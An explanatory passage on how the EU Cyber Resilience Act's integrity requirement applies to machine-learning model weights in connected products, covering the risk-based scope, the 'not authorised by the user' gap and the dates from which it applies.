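The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements" sold in the EU. These are mainly hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. The Act covers phones, commercial apps and connected doorbells, but not a sensor with no data connection. Products such as smart locks, baby monitors, alarm systems and connected toys face a stricter assessment before sale. The Act does not treat publishing free open-source software without earning money from it as a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is still responsible for the product.

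The most relevant requirement is point (f) in the first annex, which Prighter's *Annex I* reproduces. A product must protect its programs, its settings and any data it stores, sends or processes against changes "not authorised by the user", and it must report any corruption. A model's weights are data, so this requirement covers them in flash, during a download and in working memory. The same list treats confidentiality as a separate point and gives encryption as an example, so encrypting a model does not by itself meet the integrity requirement. A device that finds a damaged model and reloads it without reporting the corruption would also fall short.

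The Act does not name a method such as hashing or signing. Its requirements apply "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, according to the introduction to the list, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025). The maker of a smart lock would find it hard to justify running an unverified face-recognition model, but the maker of a toy that recognizes a few spoken words might argue that a corrupted weight does no harm. Some products may need only a load-time check, while others need run-time checks as well.

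The words "not authorised by the user" leave another gap. A fraudster who alters the model in a banking app on their own phone is the user, and so has authorized the change. Read literally, point (f) does not require the app to prevent this, although the bank has good reason to.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an unofficial copy of its articles on cyberresilienceact.eu. Most of the *Cyber Resilience Act*, including the integrity requirement, applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet the security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. In the text as adopted, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting starts on 11 September 2026. The Act has changed since its adoption, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but the current consolidated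 version is dated 20 November 2024, the day the Act was published, which suggests a correction rather than a later change to the requirements.

The same annex requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A manufacturer that wants to sell new devices with an affected Qualcomm chip in 2028 will have to explain why a published, unrepairable flaw is not exploitable in its product. This would be easier for a machine in a locked control room than for a payment terminal on a shop counter.
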